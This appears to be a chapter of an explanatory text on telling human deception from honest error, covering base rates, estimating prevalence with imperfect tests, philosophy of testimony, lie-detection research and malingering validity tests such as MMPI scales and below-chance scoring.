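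*Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci, 2026) cites research in which 34% of people admitted to having feigned symptoms, often a minor complaint such as a headache. That figure includes people who feigned a symptom only once, so it doesn't measure how many patients are feigning at any given time. For malingering itself, the paper cites rates from about 5% in clinical samples to over 50% in forensic settings, where legal consequences are at stake.

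### Careless and joking survey answers

Carelessness is noise, but a classifier still needs its rate because misleading input can come from either carelessness or deception. Bowling and colleagues estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses show notable carelessness, and that far more people are careless for part of a questionnaire. Among the Turkish students, 11% missed the instruction to choose "Neutral", which is within this range.

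Estimates of how common careless responding is depend heavily on the method. Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, in *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*, cite rates of 3.5%, 10.6% and more than 50% from different studies. A check for long runs of identical answers misses anyone who clicks back and forth across the scale, while a question about whether people ever lost concentration would catch almost everyone. Any of these rates therefore needs to be quoted with the definition used to produce it.

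Jokers may be rare in a survey and still make up most of the people who give a particular answer. Nearly all the students who claimed an artificial limb were joking, but that rate describes students who gave a very unusual answer. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 students are joking, that half of the jokers claim an artificial limb, and that three students really have one. Jokers then make up 1% of the students but 94% of those who report an artificial limb. People who invent answers to collect a survey's payment can distort rare answers in the same way. To find out how common such people are, a researcher has to count them among all respondents, including those whose false answers look ordinary.

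### Estimating the rate with an imperfect test

If nobody can establish the truth in each case, a test that makes mistakes can still give an estimate of *prevalence*, which is another name for the base rate. The test's *sensitivity* is the share of deceivers it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of other people it correctly leaves unflagged. The people it flags are a mixture of deceivers and false positives:

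**flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)**

Rearranging this gives the prevalence:

**prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the earlier example, 80% of a service's deceivers and 5% of its other users contradict themselves, so contradiction as a test for deception has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If the service flags 575 of its 10,000 users, the flagged share is 0.0575, and the estimated prevalence of deception is (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%. Counting the flagged users would have given 5.75%, nearly six times as high.

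The formula requires accurate error rates, and when deception is rare the estimate depends very heavily on the specificity. If 4% of honest users contradict themselves instead of 5%, the same 575 flags imply a prevalence of 2.3%. If 6% do, the estimate is −0.3%, which is impossible. Nearly all the flags come from honest users, so a small error in the rate at which they are flagged can outnumber the flags from deceivers. The sensitivity matters less here, since lowering it from 80% to 60% only raises the estimate from 1% to 1.4%.

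Error rates are rarely known precisely enough to estimate the prevalence of rare deception. Suppose the service estimated its 5% false-positive rate from 400 honest users, 20 of whom contradicted themselves. The 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the prevalence could be anything from zero to nearly 4%. The problem mostly disappears when deception is common. If the service flags 20% of its users, raising the false-positive rate from 4% to 6% only lowers the estimated prevalence from 21% to 19%.

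Ott and colleagues used this approach to estimate how many hotel reviews were fake on six websites. They paid 400 people a dollar each to write a convincing five-star review of a Chicago hotel, and trained a program to tell these from 400 existing five-star reviews that they assumed were truthful. The program was nearly 90% accurate on an equal mixture of the two. They then ran it on thousands of other five-star reviews of Chicago hotels.

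Because the formula often gave negative estimates, Ott and colleagues also used a Bayesian method. It treats the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as unknown, gives each a spread of possible values, and finds the combinations that fit the flags. Its estimates of prevalence always lie between 0% and 100% and come with a range. The method gave estimates of about 2% fake reviews on Hotels.com and about 6% on TripAdvisor.

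The Bayesian method allows for uncertainty about the error rates, but it can't correct an inaccurate measurement of them. To estimate the specificity, Ott and colleagues drew 400 reviews at random from each site and treated them all as truthful. Any fakes the program caught in that sample would have counted as false alarms, which lowers the estimated specificity and pushes the estimated prevalence towards zero. They estimated the sensitivity from fakes written by paid amateurs, and a hotel owner may write differently. The researchers accept that they cannot check the percentages and put more weight on the differences between sites.

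Those differences fit the idea that people deceive less when it takes more money or effort. Hotels.com and three of the other sites only accepted reviews from people who had booked a room, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor or Yelp. The estimated rate of fakes was stable or falling on the sites that required a booking and growing on the two open sites. When the researchers left out first-time reviewers on TripAdvisor, the estimate fell from about 6% to 5%, and it fell to 4% when they also left out second-time reviewers. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers only removed reviews that people had already posted. A determined faker who knew of such a rule could write two throwaway reviews first.

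### When nobody has measured the rate

Many classifiers have no measured rate of deception to start from. Starting at 50% is a strong assumption, though it may seem neutral. From there, a single contradiction with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises the probability of deception to 94%.

A better approach is to calculate with a range of plausible rates and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the service believes, from experience with similar services, that between 0.1% and 5% of its users are deceivers. After a contradiction, the probability of deception is between 1.6% and 46%. Even this wide range may be enough to settle the decision. If the service would ask for a document at any probability above 1% and close an account only above 90%, it should ask for the document and leave the account open, wherever the true rate falls between 0.1% and 5%.

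Now suppose it is also considering whether to delay a payment, and would do so if the probability of deception were above 20%. This decision does depend on the base rate. To find where it changes, divide the odds at the threshold by the likelihood ratio:

**prior odds at which the decision changes = threshold odds / likelihood ratio**

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Dividing by 16 gives odds of about 0.016, which corresponds to a base rate of 1.5%. The service only needs an estimate good enough to tell whether the rate is above or below 1.5%.

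The service can estimate how common deception is by thoroughly checking a random sample of users, including users who have aroused no suspicion. If it checked 300 users and found no deceivers, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%, and it should not delay payments because of a contradiction alone. This assumes that the checks would have exposed any deceiver. If they miss half of the deceivers, the limit rises to about 2%, and the service would have to check roughly 100 more users to rule out a rate of 1.5%.

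## Whether to start from trust or from suspicion

A new service has no sample of checked users, but it must still handle what its first user tells it. It can accept what she says unless there is a reason to doubt it, or not accept it until there is a reason to trust it. Philosophers have disagreed about this choice since the eighteenth century. They call the subject *testimony*, meaning anything one person tells another, whether or not in court.

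In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) imagines a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane. Her listener has no evidence about whether she is honest. Thomas Reid held that the listener may believe her. Tyler Burge, a modern defender of Reid's view, states it as the Acceptance Principle: people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. David Hume held that we may rely on what people tell us only because we have found that such reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call Reid's position *anti-reductionism* and Hume's *reductionism*, because Hume's reduces the right to believe others to perception, memory and inference.

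### The case for each default

Reid argued that if people learned to trust from experience, trust would grow with age, but small children believe nearly everything and become more careful later. He concluded that nature intends us to rely on other people's reason before we can use our own. A reductionist can accept this as a description of children but deny that it justifies their beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, James Van Cleve takes this view, holding that children's trust is useful to them but not yet justified by evidence. Reid's argument is also of little help to a benefits office, which can keep records.

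C. A. J. Coady argued that testimony must be generally reliable in any language that people can interpret. To learn the language of a group of Martians, a visitor would have to match their words to the things around them, which works only if what they say generally fits the world. Graham's counterexample is a community of sincere people with terrible memories. They are right about what is in front of them, which is enough for them to understand each other, but mostly wrong about everything else. Even if Coady is right, his conclusion is about testimony as a whole, and people may still lie about their savings on a form when reporting a lower figure would get them more money.

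Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth. But lying can be rational too. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a speaker who wants to produce some effect in an audience should say whatever will produce it, true or false. Burge does allow for liars. On Graham's reading, someone who believes a liar can still be justified, like someone who trusts her eyes during an optical illusion, until she has reason to think that conditions are no longer normal. A high measured rate of deception would be such a reason.

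The main objection to Hume is that nobody has checked enough testimony. Most people have never verified what they believe about ancient history or medicine, and when they try, they usually consult another person or a book, which is more testimony. Van Cleve answers that he has personally confirmed thousands of statements, such as that there was beer in the fridge. He argues that the number of checks that came out well matters, not the share of his beliefs he has checked. But his checks were not a random sample. People mostly check what is easy to check, and few people lie about things like beer in the fridge. An office can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of its own claims, so it can meet Hume's demand much more easily than a person can.

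In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker asks for less than Hume did. A listener doesn't have to show that testimony in general is reliable, but she does need grounds for trusting this speaker on this occasion, and she can get them by watching for signs of dishonesty. Fricker argues that if she believes the speaker without such grounds, she is gullible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes one case that supports this view and one that seems to count against it. Believing an anonymous blogger just because one has no evidence against him seems irresponsible. Yet a traveller who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems justified in following his directions, although she knows almost nothing about him. One reply on Fricker's behalf is that the traveller can draw on what she knows about the situation. She might reason, for instance,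 that a passer-by has nothing to gain by misdirecting her.

### How well people spot lies

Fricker's proposal works only if people can tell from watching a speaker whether he is honest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, each person judged 16 messages lasting a little under a minute. Half the messages were lies in nearly all the studies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, recognising 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

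Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students. People who felt confident in their judgements were no more accurate either.

One objection is that students have nothing to hide when they lie because an experimenter told them to. Graham's *Deception detection research* describes an experiment by the communication researcher Timothy Levine in which the liars did have something to hide. Students played a quiz for money with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the quizmaster left the room, the partner suggested looking at the answers. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it afterwards. Another 127 students watched recorded interviews and correctly judged 56% of the honest denials and 53%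 of the dishonest ones.

In that first group of 126, all 96 students who hadn't cheated said so, which brought the number of denials to 114. Someone who believed every denial would have been right 84% of the time, compared with about 56% for someone who judged them as accurately as the students watching the recordings.

The judges believed 95% of the true confessions, but they also believed 88% of the false ones, which Levine had asked some of the honest students to record. The judges were probably relying on the sensible assumption that few people confess to something they didn't do.

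*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) attributes the poor results mainly to the weakness of the available cues, not to people's choice of the wrong ones. People around the world say that liars avoid eye contact, but Graham reports that eye contact is unrelated to lying. A few other cues, such as a higher voice, may be real but are far too weak to identify an individual liar. Bond and DePaulo also found that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive whether or not they are lying. An official who judges claimants by their manner may therefore distrust those who most need the money.

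In the terms used earlier, a judge's verdict of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of 47% divided by 39%, or about 1.2. It is almost worthless as evidence. Hee Sun Park and Levine worked out how a judge's overall accuracy depends on how many of the messages are honest:

**share judged correctly = accuracy on truths × share of honest messages + accuracy on lies × share of lies**

The table applies this formula to Bond and DePaulo's averages, assuming that judges' accuracy on truths and their accuracy on lies don't change with the proportion of lies.

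| Honest messages | Average judge correct | Correct if one believes everything | "Lying" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 61% | 99% | 1% |

When more than about 55% of messages are honest, someone who believes every message will be right more often than the average judge. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the formula in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. As the formula predicts, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

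Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concludes from this kind of research that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Fricker has replied that listeners can also use the speaker's record, the plausibility of the statement and any motive to lie. A shop assistant, for example, has no obvious reason to lie about whether a shoe is in stock. Graham accepts that these are good reasons but doubts that a listener always has them. A benefits office often has them, and a rule that compares a claim with bank records doesn't depend on how the claimant comes across. The 54% figure is a reason to distrust impressions of strangers, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of such a rule.

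### Truth by default, and vigilance

People are bad at spotting lies, but Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that they get by because most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is usually right. He says people don't normally consider that a statement might be a lie until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive or a conflict with known facts. Levine once regarded this habit as lazy thinking. He now thinks it is useful because communication would hardly work without it, though it leaves people open to the occasional lie.

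Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares this theory with a rival, which holds that people reason in a roughly Bayesian way from whatever information they have. The two theories predict much the same behaviour. The difference matters little to someone designing a classifier, since a rule can start from a high probability of honesty whether or not people do.

Suspicion makes people more likely to call something a lie without making them better at telling lies from truths. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) argues that suspicious people catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Similarly, Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where judges recognised more of the lies, they tended to recognise fewer of the truths.

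Sperber and colleagues object to the idea that people trust by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it. They point out that someone who wasn't already paying attention could not notice those circumstances. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. People walk close to strangers without fear, but they pay some attention to where everyone is going and look harder when someone behaves oddly. Sperber and colleagues call the equivalent in conversation *epistemic vigilance*, and they regard it as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself.

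They also question the evidence that belief is automatic. Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist whose work influenced Levine, showed people statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then told them whether each was true. When he distracted participants at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. But the participants had no reason to care whether these statements were true, and the effect disappeared when other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter to the listener.

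In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. If he is right, a receiver that measures a high rate of honesty and then stops checking can't expect the rate to stay high. Fake reviews have increased on the hotel sites that let anyone post, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

### Carelessness as the usual explanation

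Hanlon's razor is the advice never to attribute to malice what carelessness (in the usual version, "stupidity") can explain. Using it to judge inputs means assuming that careless people outnumber malicious ones by so much that carelessness is the more likely cause of any error it could have produced.

Whether that is true depends on the mix of users and on the error. If deceivers make a certain false entry four times as often as careless people do, carelessness is the more likely explanation only when careless people are more than four times as common as deceivers. Suppose 10% of users are careless and 1% are deceivers. The odds of deception to carelessness are then 4 to 10, and deception accounts for 29% of the false entries from these two groups. If 5% are deceivers, it accounts for 67%. Carelessness could explain the entry equally well in both cases, so we can't infer that it caused the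 entry just because it could have.

Hanlon's razor, the rule of assuming a mistake before malice, would be a poor rule for Universal Credit, where fraud costs far more than claimants' mistakes. It would be a better rule for Pension Credit, where fraud costs less than those mistakes. It also fails for the students who claimed as a joke to have artificial limbs, although a slip of the hand could explain any one of their answers.

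Repeated mistakes can also outweigh a starting presumption of trust. If careless mistakes help a claimant as often as they hurt her, five independent mistakes will all help her only one time in 32. Such a run is evidence against carelessness, but it doesn't prove deception, because an honest misunderstanding could also push every answer the same way.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Some philosophers think that believing someone is being deceptive can wrong that person even when the evidence favours the belief. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder imagine a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. At a reception, someone spills wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it when he comes home and concludes that he has been drinking. Her evidence is quite good, but he may feel that she has wronged him by believing it, even if she says nothing.

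Basu also discusses a waiter who reads that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that the Black man at his table will tip badly. The complaint here is that the waiter judges the man by what other people have done.

One explanation of these cases is *moral encroachment*, the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence it needs. On this view, the wife may need more than a smell of wine to be justified in believing that her husband has been drinking, because the belief would wrong him if it were false.

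The main objection is that belief should depend only on evidence, and the hurt a belief would cause is not evidence that it is false. If the evidence makes it 95% likely that a claimant lied, his feelings can't reduce that to 80%. Those who take this view can often explain what is wrong with prejudiced beliefs without moral encroachment. Georgi Gardiner, for example, argues that such beliefs usually fail by the ordinary standards of evidence. An average for a large group is weak evidence about one diner, and the waiter may be ignoring better evidence in front of him. Likewise, a classifier that relied on prejudiced medical records would make a factual mistake as well as treat people unfairly.

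That reply doesn't cover the wife, whose evidence really is good. But a classifier can avoid part of the dispute by keeping its probabilities separate from its labels. Moral encroachment is usually a view about when someone may believe outright that a person lied, and it need not change the probability. Suppose 80% of the users a service flags are deceivers. Both sides can accept that figure and still refuse to record every flagged user as a liar. They are more likely to disagree when the figure is 99% and rests entirely on what similar people have done. A defender of moral encroachment may still ask for evidence about this particular person, while the objector may think 99% is enough.

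### What a default of trust requires

A classifier that starts from trust acts on what a person says without first requiring proof that she is honest. It treats her as suspect only on evidence that deceivers produce more often than other people do. An undeclared bank account is such evidence, though how much it counts depends on how often honest people forget to declare one. An official's feeling that she seemed nervous barely counts. If she then shows that the account belongs to someone else with the same name, the classifier has to drop the suspicion as readily as it adopted it.

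A receiver can trust that a person is sincere without assuming that her answer is correct. Conrad and Schober's interviewers, for example, might have trusted a respondent's honesty and still asked what she meant by "moving expenses".

A receiver who trusts by default can still treat deception as possible and keep checking. Checking someone at random doesn't imply suspicion of them, and if Sperber is right, checks help keep the default reasonable. The default also has to suit the population. If most messages a service receives about some matter are lies, as in the first row of the table, it would be a mistake to believe each one until something looks wrong. The service could still believe the same people about matters where they have nothing to gain by lying.

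## Evidence that separates error from deception

A classifier that trusts users by default still needs criteria for detecting deception. When someone has given several wrong answers, it can check whether the errors point in one direction, help the person who made them, fit together, persist, and become more common as the questions get harder. Deceivers and honest people can differ in each of these ways. But in each case an innocent process can also look like deception, and the likelihood ratio depends on how common that process is.

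### Patterns in the errors

Honest errors can be as one-sided as a liar's, which mostly point one way, although random noise produces errors in both directions. Yogarajah, Teodoro and Agrawal (2026), in *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder*, describe a study in which people with a tremor kept a diary for five days while wearing a device that measured the tremor continuously. People with functional tremor, one form of functional neurological disorder, overestimated how long they had been shaking by 65%, and people with other kinds of tremor by 28%. Yogarajah and colleagues regard these errors as unintentional, because symptoms seem to grow when people pay attention to them.

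Errors that help the sender are stronger evidence, since people seldom lie against their own interests. But even if careless mistakes help and hurt claimants equally often, the ones an office finds may not. Suppose claimants notice and correct three quarters of the mistakes that would cost them money, and none of those that bring them money. Then 80% of the remaining mistakes are in the claimant's favour, and five in a row will all help her about a third of the time, not one time in 32. (These figures are invented.)

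A liar's false answers also tend to agree with one another. Someone who falsely reports living alone has to repeat the lie on every form, whereas independent mistakes rarely agree. But honest mistakes can agree when they share a source. A claimant who copies last year's form will copy its errors too.

People's answers can also disagree without any intent to deceive. *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures* (Pick, Millman and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 people with functional seizures or movement problems to 50 people with depression or anxiety and 50 healthy people. The first group reported more everyday lapses of memory and attention than the other two. Tests found problems mainly with sustained attention and switching between rules, and these patients passed a validity test about as often as everyone else. A gap between what patients report and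 how they perform is therefore weak evidence that they are pretending.

An error that persists after someone has pointed it out is unlikely to be an accidental slip. It could be a lie, an honest misunderstanding that nobody has cleared up, or part of an illness. In functional cognitive disorder, people struggle with mental tasks that they can do well at other times. Ball, Swirski and colleagues (2021) note in *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration* that this inconsistency persists when a doctor points it out to the patient.

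Honest people usually make more mistakes as questions get harder, while someone feigning an impairment has to work out which questions an impaired person would fail. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, describe a test of 100 puzzles by Frederick and Foster. People with real impairments could solve the easiest puzzles, and even healthy people had to guess on the hardest. Genuine test-takers' scores fell gradually as the puzzles got harder, while malingerers scored below chance on the easy puzzles and moved towards chance on the hard ones.

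Orthey and colleagues describe another case, in which a patient suspected of malingering had to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then pick it out from two numbers. The longer delays only looked harder, since a five-year-old scored above chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after 10 and 15.

However, a task that looks easy may be hard for someone with a particular illness. Ball and colleagues gave a word-list test to 21 people with functional cognitive disorder and 17 with early neurodegeneration. Both groups had trouble recognising words from the list, although recognition seems easier than unaided recall. Yet after a 20-minute delay, the functional group recalled the words significantly better than the neurodegeneration group. Recognition and recall may depend on partly different mental processes, so someone can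 honestly fail a recognition test even if they pass a recall test.

These innocent explanations are much less plausible when the person must have known the truth. Yogarajah and colleagues accept that patients with functional disorders may misjudge how severe their symptoms are, but say these patients typically know whether they can walk. If a man says he can't walk but a video shows him playing football, he is probably exaggerating or inventing his disability.

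### Scoring worse than a guesser

Forced-choice tests can provide evidence that a person knew the right answer and avoided it. Each question has one right answer and one wrong one, and the examiner tells the person to guess when unsure. Suppose a man says he can't tell red from green. The examiner shows him a red square and a green square 100 times and asks him to pick the green one each time. He will get about half right if he sees no difference, and he should do better if he sees some. To score well below half, he must usually recognise the green square and choose the other one. *Below-chance performance* is therefore evidence that he can tell the colours apart.

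Suppose he scores 38. Someone who is guessing has about a 1% chance of scoring 38 or less, but that doesn't mean there is a 1% chance that he was guessing.

To find the likelihood ratio, one has to specify how a deceiver would behave. Suppose a deceiver gives the correct answer with probability q on each question, while a guesser gives it with probability 0.5. For k correct answers out of 100:

**likelihood ratio = (q/0.5)^k × ((1 − q)/0.5)^(100 − k)**

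If deceivers answer correctly 40% of the time, a score of 38 is about 17 times as likely from a deceiver as from a guesser (0.8^38 × 1.2^62). If 5% of the people tested are deceivers, the odds of deception before the test are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 17 gives 17 to 19, a probability of about 47%. So the man is still slightly more likely to be honest than deceptive, even though only 1% of guessers would score 38 or lower.

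| Score out of 100 | Chance that a guesser scores this or lower | Likelihood ratio for this exact score | Probability of deception, from a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18% | 1 | 5% |
| 41 | 4.4% | 5 | 21% |
| 38 | 1.0% | 17 | 47% |
| 35 | 0.2% | 57 | 75% |
| 30 | 0.004% | 432 | 96% |

Each additional wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so a slightly lower score is much stronger evidence. The probability of malingering also depends on the base rate. Leonhard (2023), in *Review of Statistical and Methodological Issues in the Forensic Prediction of Malingering*, reports that researchers commonly put this rate at 40% in legal settings. At that base rate, a score of 38 gives a 92% probability of malingering.

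The ratio of 17 also depends on the assumption that a deceiver is right 40% of the time. A deceiver who was right only 20% of the time would almost never score as high as 38, so that score would favour guessing over this kind of deception by nearly 300 to 1. The assumption least favourable to the man is that a deceiver is right 38% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 18, still not quite enough to raise the probability of deception from a 5% base rate to 50%.

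In practice, examiners may accept much weaker evidence. Widely used criteria for malingering, published in 1999, counted a forced-choice score as below chance only if a guesser had less than a 5% chance of scoring that low. According to Leonhard, a 2020 revision dropped this limit, and a score can now count even if a guesser had up to a 20% chance of scoring that low. On a 100-question test, this raises the highest qualifying score from 41 to 45. The table shows that a score of 45 does not help distinguish a guesser from a deceiver who is right 40% of the time.

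A person can also score below chance without intending to deceive, if they misunderstood the instructions and consistently chose the wrong square. The 1999 criteria, as Darzi and colleagues summarise them, also require that psychiatric, neurological or developmental factors don't fully explain the person's behaviour.

Orthey and colleagues report that in laboratory studies, tests based on below-chance scores detected 40% to 60% of feigners and correctly classified about 95% of genuine performers. A failed test therefore has a likelihood ratio of roughly 8 to 12 in favor of deception. A pass only about halves the odds of deception, partly because many feigners deliberately mix right and wrong answers.

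Examiners often use validity tests with a pass mark far above chance. The Test of Memory Malingering has 50 questions, and a common rule fails anyone who scores below 45. In one study that Leonhard cites, about 89% of people classed as honest got all 50 right on the second trial. Someone who scores 43 has done unusually badly but clearly wasn't avoiding the right answers throughout. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* treats a score significantly below chance as the essential sign of malingering, but says researchers still need to establish what scores like 43 mean. Yogarajah and colleagues report that people with dementia, epilepsy or serious head injuries commonly fail a single validity test, possibly because of pain, tiredness or poor attention.

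### Separating random answers from exaggerated ones

A questionnaire about symptoms has no answer key, so a person can't score below chance on it. Instead, psychologists examine whether the answers depend on the content of the questions. *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous* (Denison and Wiernik, 2022) uses this dependence to distinguish carelessness from faking, since someone who is faking has to read each question to decide on a false answer.

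The second edition of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2) has separate scales for these two problems. The test asks people to mark 567 statements true or false. The *VRIN* scale (variable response inconsistency) compares answers to pairs of statements with similar or opposite meanings. To take an invented example, someone who marks both "I sleep soundly" and "I lie awake most nights" as true has contradicted himself. A person who answers by tossing a coin will contradict himself on about half the pairs. The *TRIN* scale (true response inconsistency) uses pairs with opposite meanings to detect people who mark nearly everything true or nearly everything false.

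The *F* scales (infrequency) count answers that few people give. Someone who exaggerates an illness tends to claim too many rare symptoms, which raises the score, but so does answering at random. One of these scales, Fp, has 27 items, and fewer than 20% of psychiatric inpatients, and of the general population, give the answer that counts towards the score. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will give that answer half the time and score about 13.5 on average. In *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics*, De Marchi and Balboni (2018) told 35 Italian prison inmates to feign a mental illness and another 36 to answer honestly. The first group averaged 9.7 and the second 4.6. A person answering at random would therefore typically look more like a malingerer than the inmates who were feigning.

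For this reason, examiners read VRIN and TRIN first. If either is too high, they can't interpret the F score, because it may only reflect random or fixed answering. If both are acceptable, a high F score probably reflects what the person chose to report. Two studies show how much this order matters, because they interpreted an F score of 120 differently (on the MMPI's usual scale, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10). *Evaluation of the Executive Functioning and Psychological Adjustment of Child-to-Parent Offenders* used the adolescent version and treated a score of 120 or more as a sign of random answering. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* used a revised adult version and treated 120 as definite over-reporting, but only after excluding patients with invalid VRIN or TRIN scores.

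Failing the consistency check is not evidence of deception. When Ball and colleagues applied it to their patients, two people with functional cognitive disorder and four with early neurodegeneration failed it or left so many questions blank that they might have failed. None of the 25 healthy volunteers did. The researchers excluded these six patients' questionnaires from further analysis but did not conclude that the patients were lying.

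A high F score with consistent answers doesn't prove deception either. People who have many real physical symptoms or are in unusual circumstances can also score high. De Marchi and Balboni report that inmates who are not malingering often score high on F and Fp, probably because of their situation. Another researcher therefore built a separate scale, Fc, from answers that are rare among criminal offenders.

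Mazza, Orrù and colleagues (2019), in *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers*, tested these scales on 132 Italians seeking compensation for psychological harm. A psychiatrist and a psychologist first judged whether each person's documents, behaviour and daily life fitted the diagnosis. The average score on the revised F scale was 63 when these fitted the diagnosis, 71 for people classed as exaggerating, and 84 for people classed as inventing symptoms.

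The averages are in the expected order, but individual scores are harder to interpret. Mazza and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a cut-off of 100 on this scale identified 71% of people feigning mental disorders. If the scores of the 39 people classed as inventing symptoms were roughly normally distributed, only about one in eight would have reached 100. Either those people exaggerated less than the feigners in the meta-analysis, or the experts misjudged some of them.

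### How researchers validate the tests

To measure how well a test detects deception, researchers need people they already know are deceiving. The easiest way is to tell volunteers to feign, which is called a *simulation design*. The researchers then know who is pretending, but not whether real deceivers behave the same way. Volunteers have less to gain or lose than real claimants, and less time to prepare. Denison and Wiernik cite research showing that people who fake on instruction behave differently from people who fake of their own accord.

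Instructed carelessness has the same problem. Denison and Wiernik criticise an experiment in which researchers told people, on alternate pages, to choose any answer whether or not it applied to them. Those instructions encouraged people to vary their answers, so there were few long runs of identical answers to find, and the researchers concluded that checks for such runs don't work. Some people who are careless of their own accord do click the same option repeatedly.

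In a *known-groups design*, researchers compare people classed as honest or deceptive on other evidence. De Marchi and Balboni used both designs with the same tests. Their known groups were 22 inmates suspected of malingering and 35 they considered genuine patients. Besides Fp and Fc, they used SIMS, a questionnaire about implausible symptoms, and NIM, a nine-item scale of very negative self-descriptions. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen feigner or suspect would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, where 0.50 is chance.

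| Scale | Inmates told to feign, against honest inmates without a psychiatric history | Suspected malingerers, against presumed genuine patients |
|---|---|---|
| SIMS | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| NIM | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Fp | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Fc | 0.84 | 0.39 |

All four scales worked well in the simulation, but none was clearly better than chance in the known groups. At the cut-off that De Marchi and Balboni used, SIMS flagged every inmate told to feign and 17% of the honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 6. In the known groups, it flagged 77% of the suspects but also 51% of the patients, a ratio of only 1.5. The simulation made the task too easy by comparing feigners with healthy people, whereas a clinician usually has to tell feigners from people who are really ill.

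The known groups are also questionable. The suspects were inmates who were given a psychiatric diagnosis only after they were imprisoned and who reported few symptoms on a checklist. But prison can make people ill, and someone trying to look ill would be unlikely to report few symptoms. De Marchi and Balboni accept that their criteria were somewhat arbitrary, so the poor results may be partly due to wrong labels.

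Many studies instead use other validity tests to form the groups, but this makes the reasoning circular. If two tests wrongly flag the same ill people, each will make the other look accurate. *Cumulative False Positive Rates Given Multiple Performance Validity Tests* (Bilder, Sugar and Hellemann, 2014) describes a study that excluded patients from the honest group if they had failed two or more validity tests. This removed the honest patients most likely to fail and made the remaining tests look less prone to false positives than they were.

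Some researchers have taken this kind of criticism much further, calling validity tests "junk science". *SVTs and PVTs are Not Junk Science* replies that these critics ignore a large body of research and wrongly treat the tests like polygraphs.

A third design uses a simulated honest group. Orthey and colleagues compared 73 students pretending to be colour-blind with 10,000 simulated people who guessed on every question. The simulation shows how often guessing would produce a given score, but not whether real patients guess. Some colour-blind people might have picked the green square by its brightness, because pure green looks much brighter than pure red on most screens. Real patients may also get tired or favour one side of the screen.

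### When signs overlap

When someone fails several validity tests, multiplying the tests' likelihood ratios is correct only if the tests are independent among deceivers and also among honest people. Otherwise, the calculation counts some of the same evidence more than once. For example, if a claims office finds that a claimant didn't declare a savings account, it learns little more from finding that the claimant didn't declare the interest on it either.

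Bilder and colleagues quote an early calculation for six validity tests, each of which 10% of honest people fail. Multiplying the six rates gave a one-in-a-million chance that an honest person would fail them all. But someone who fails one test because of illness or limited schooling may well fail the next for the same reason. One review of 22 studies found an average correlation of 0.31 between validity tests. With eight tests, an honest person's chance of failing at least four is 0.5% if the tests are independent, but 4.1% with that correlation. Among neurological patients who took eight tests and had no incentive to fail, 15% failed at least four, although judging from the percentages, this group probably contained only about 20 people.

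The correct calculation for two signs is:

**ratio for both signs = ratio for the first × ratio for the second among people who show the first**

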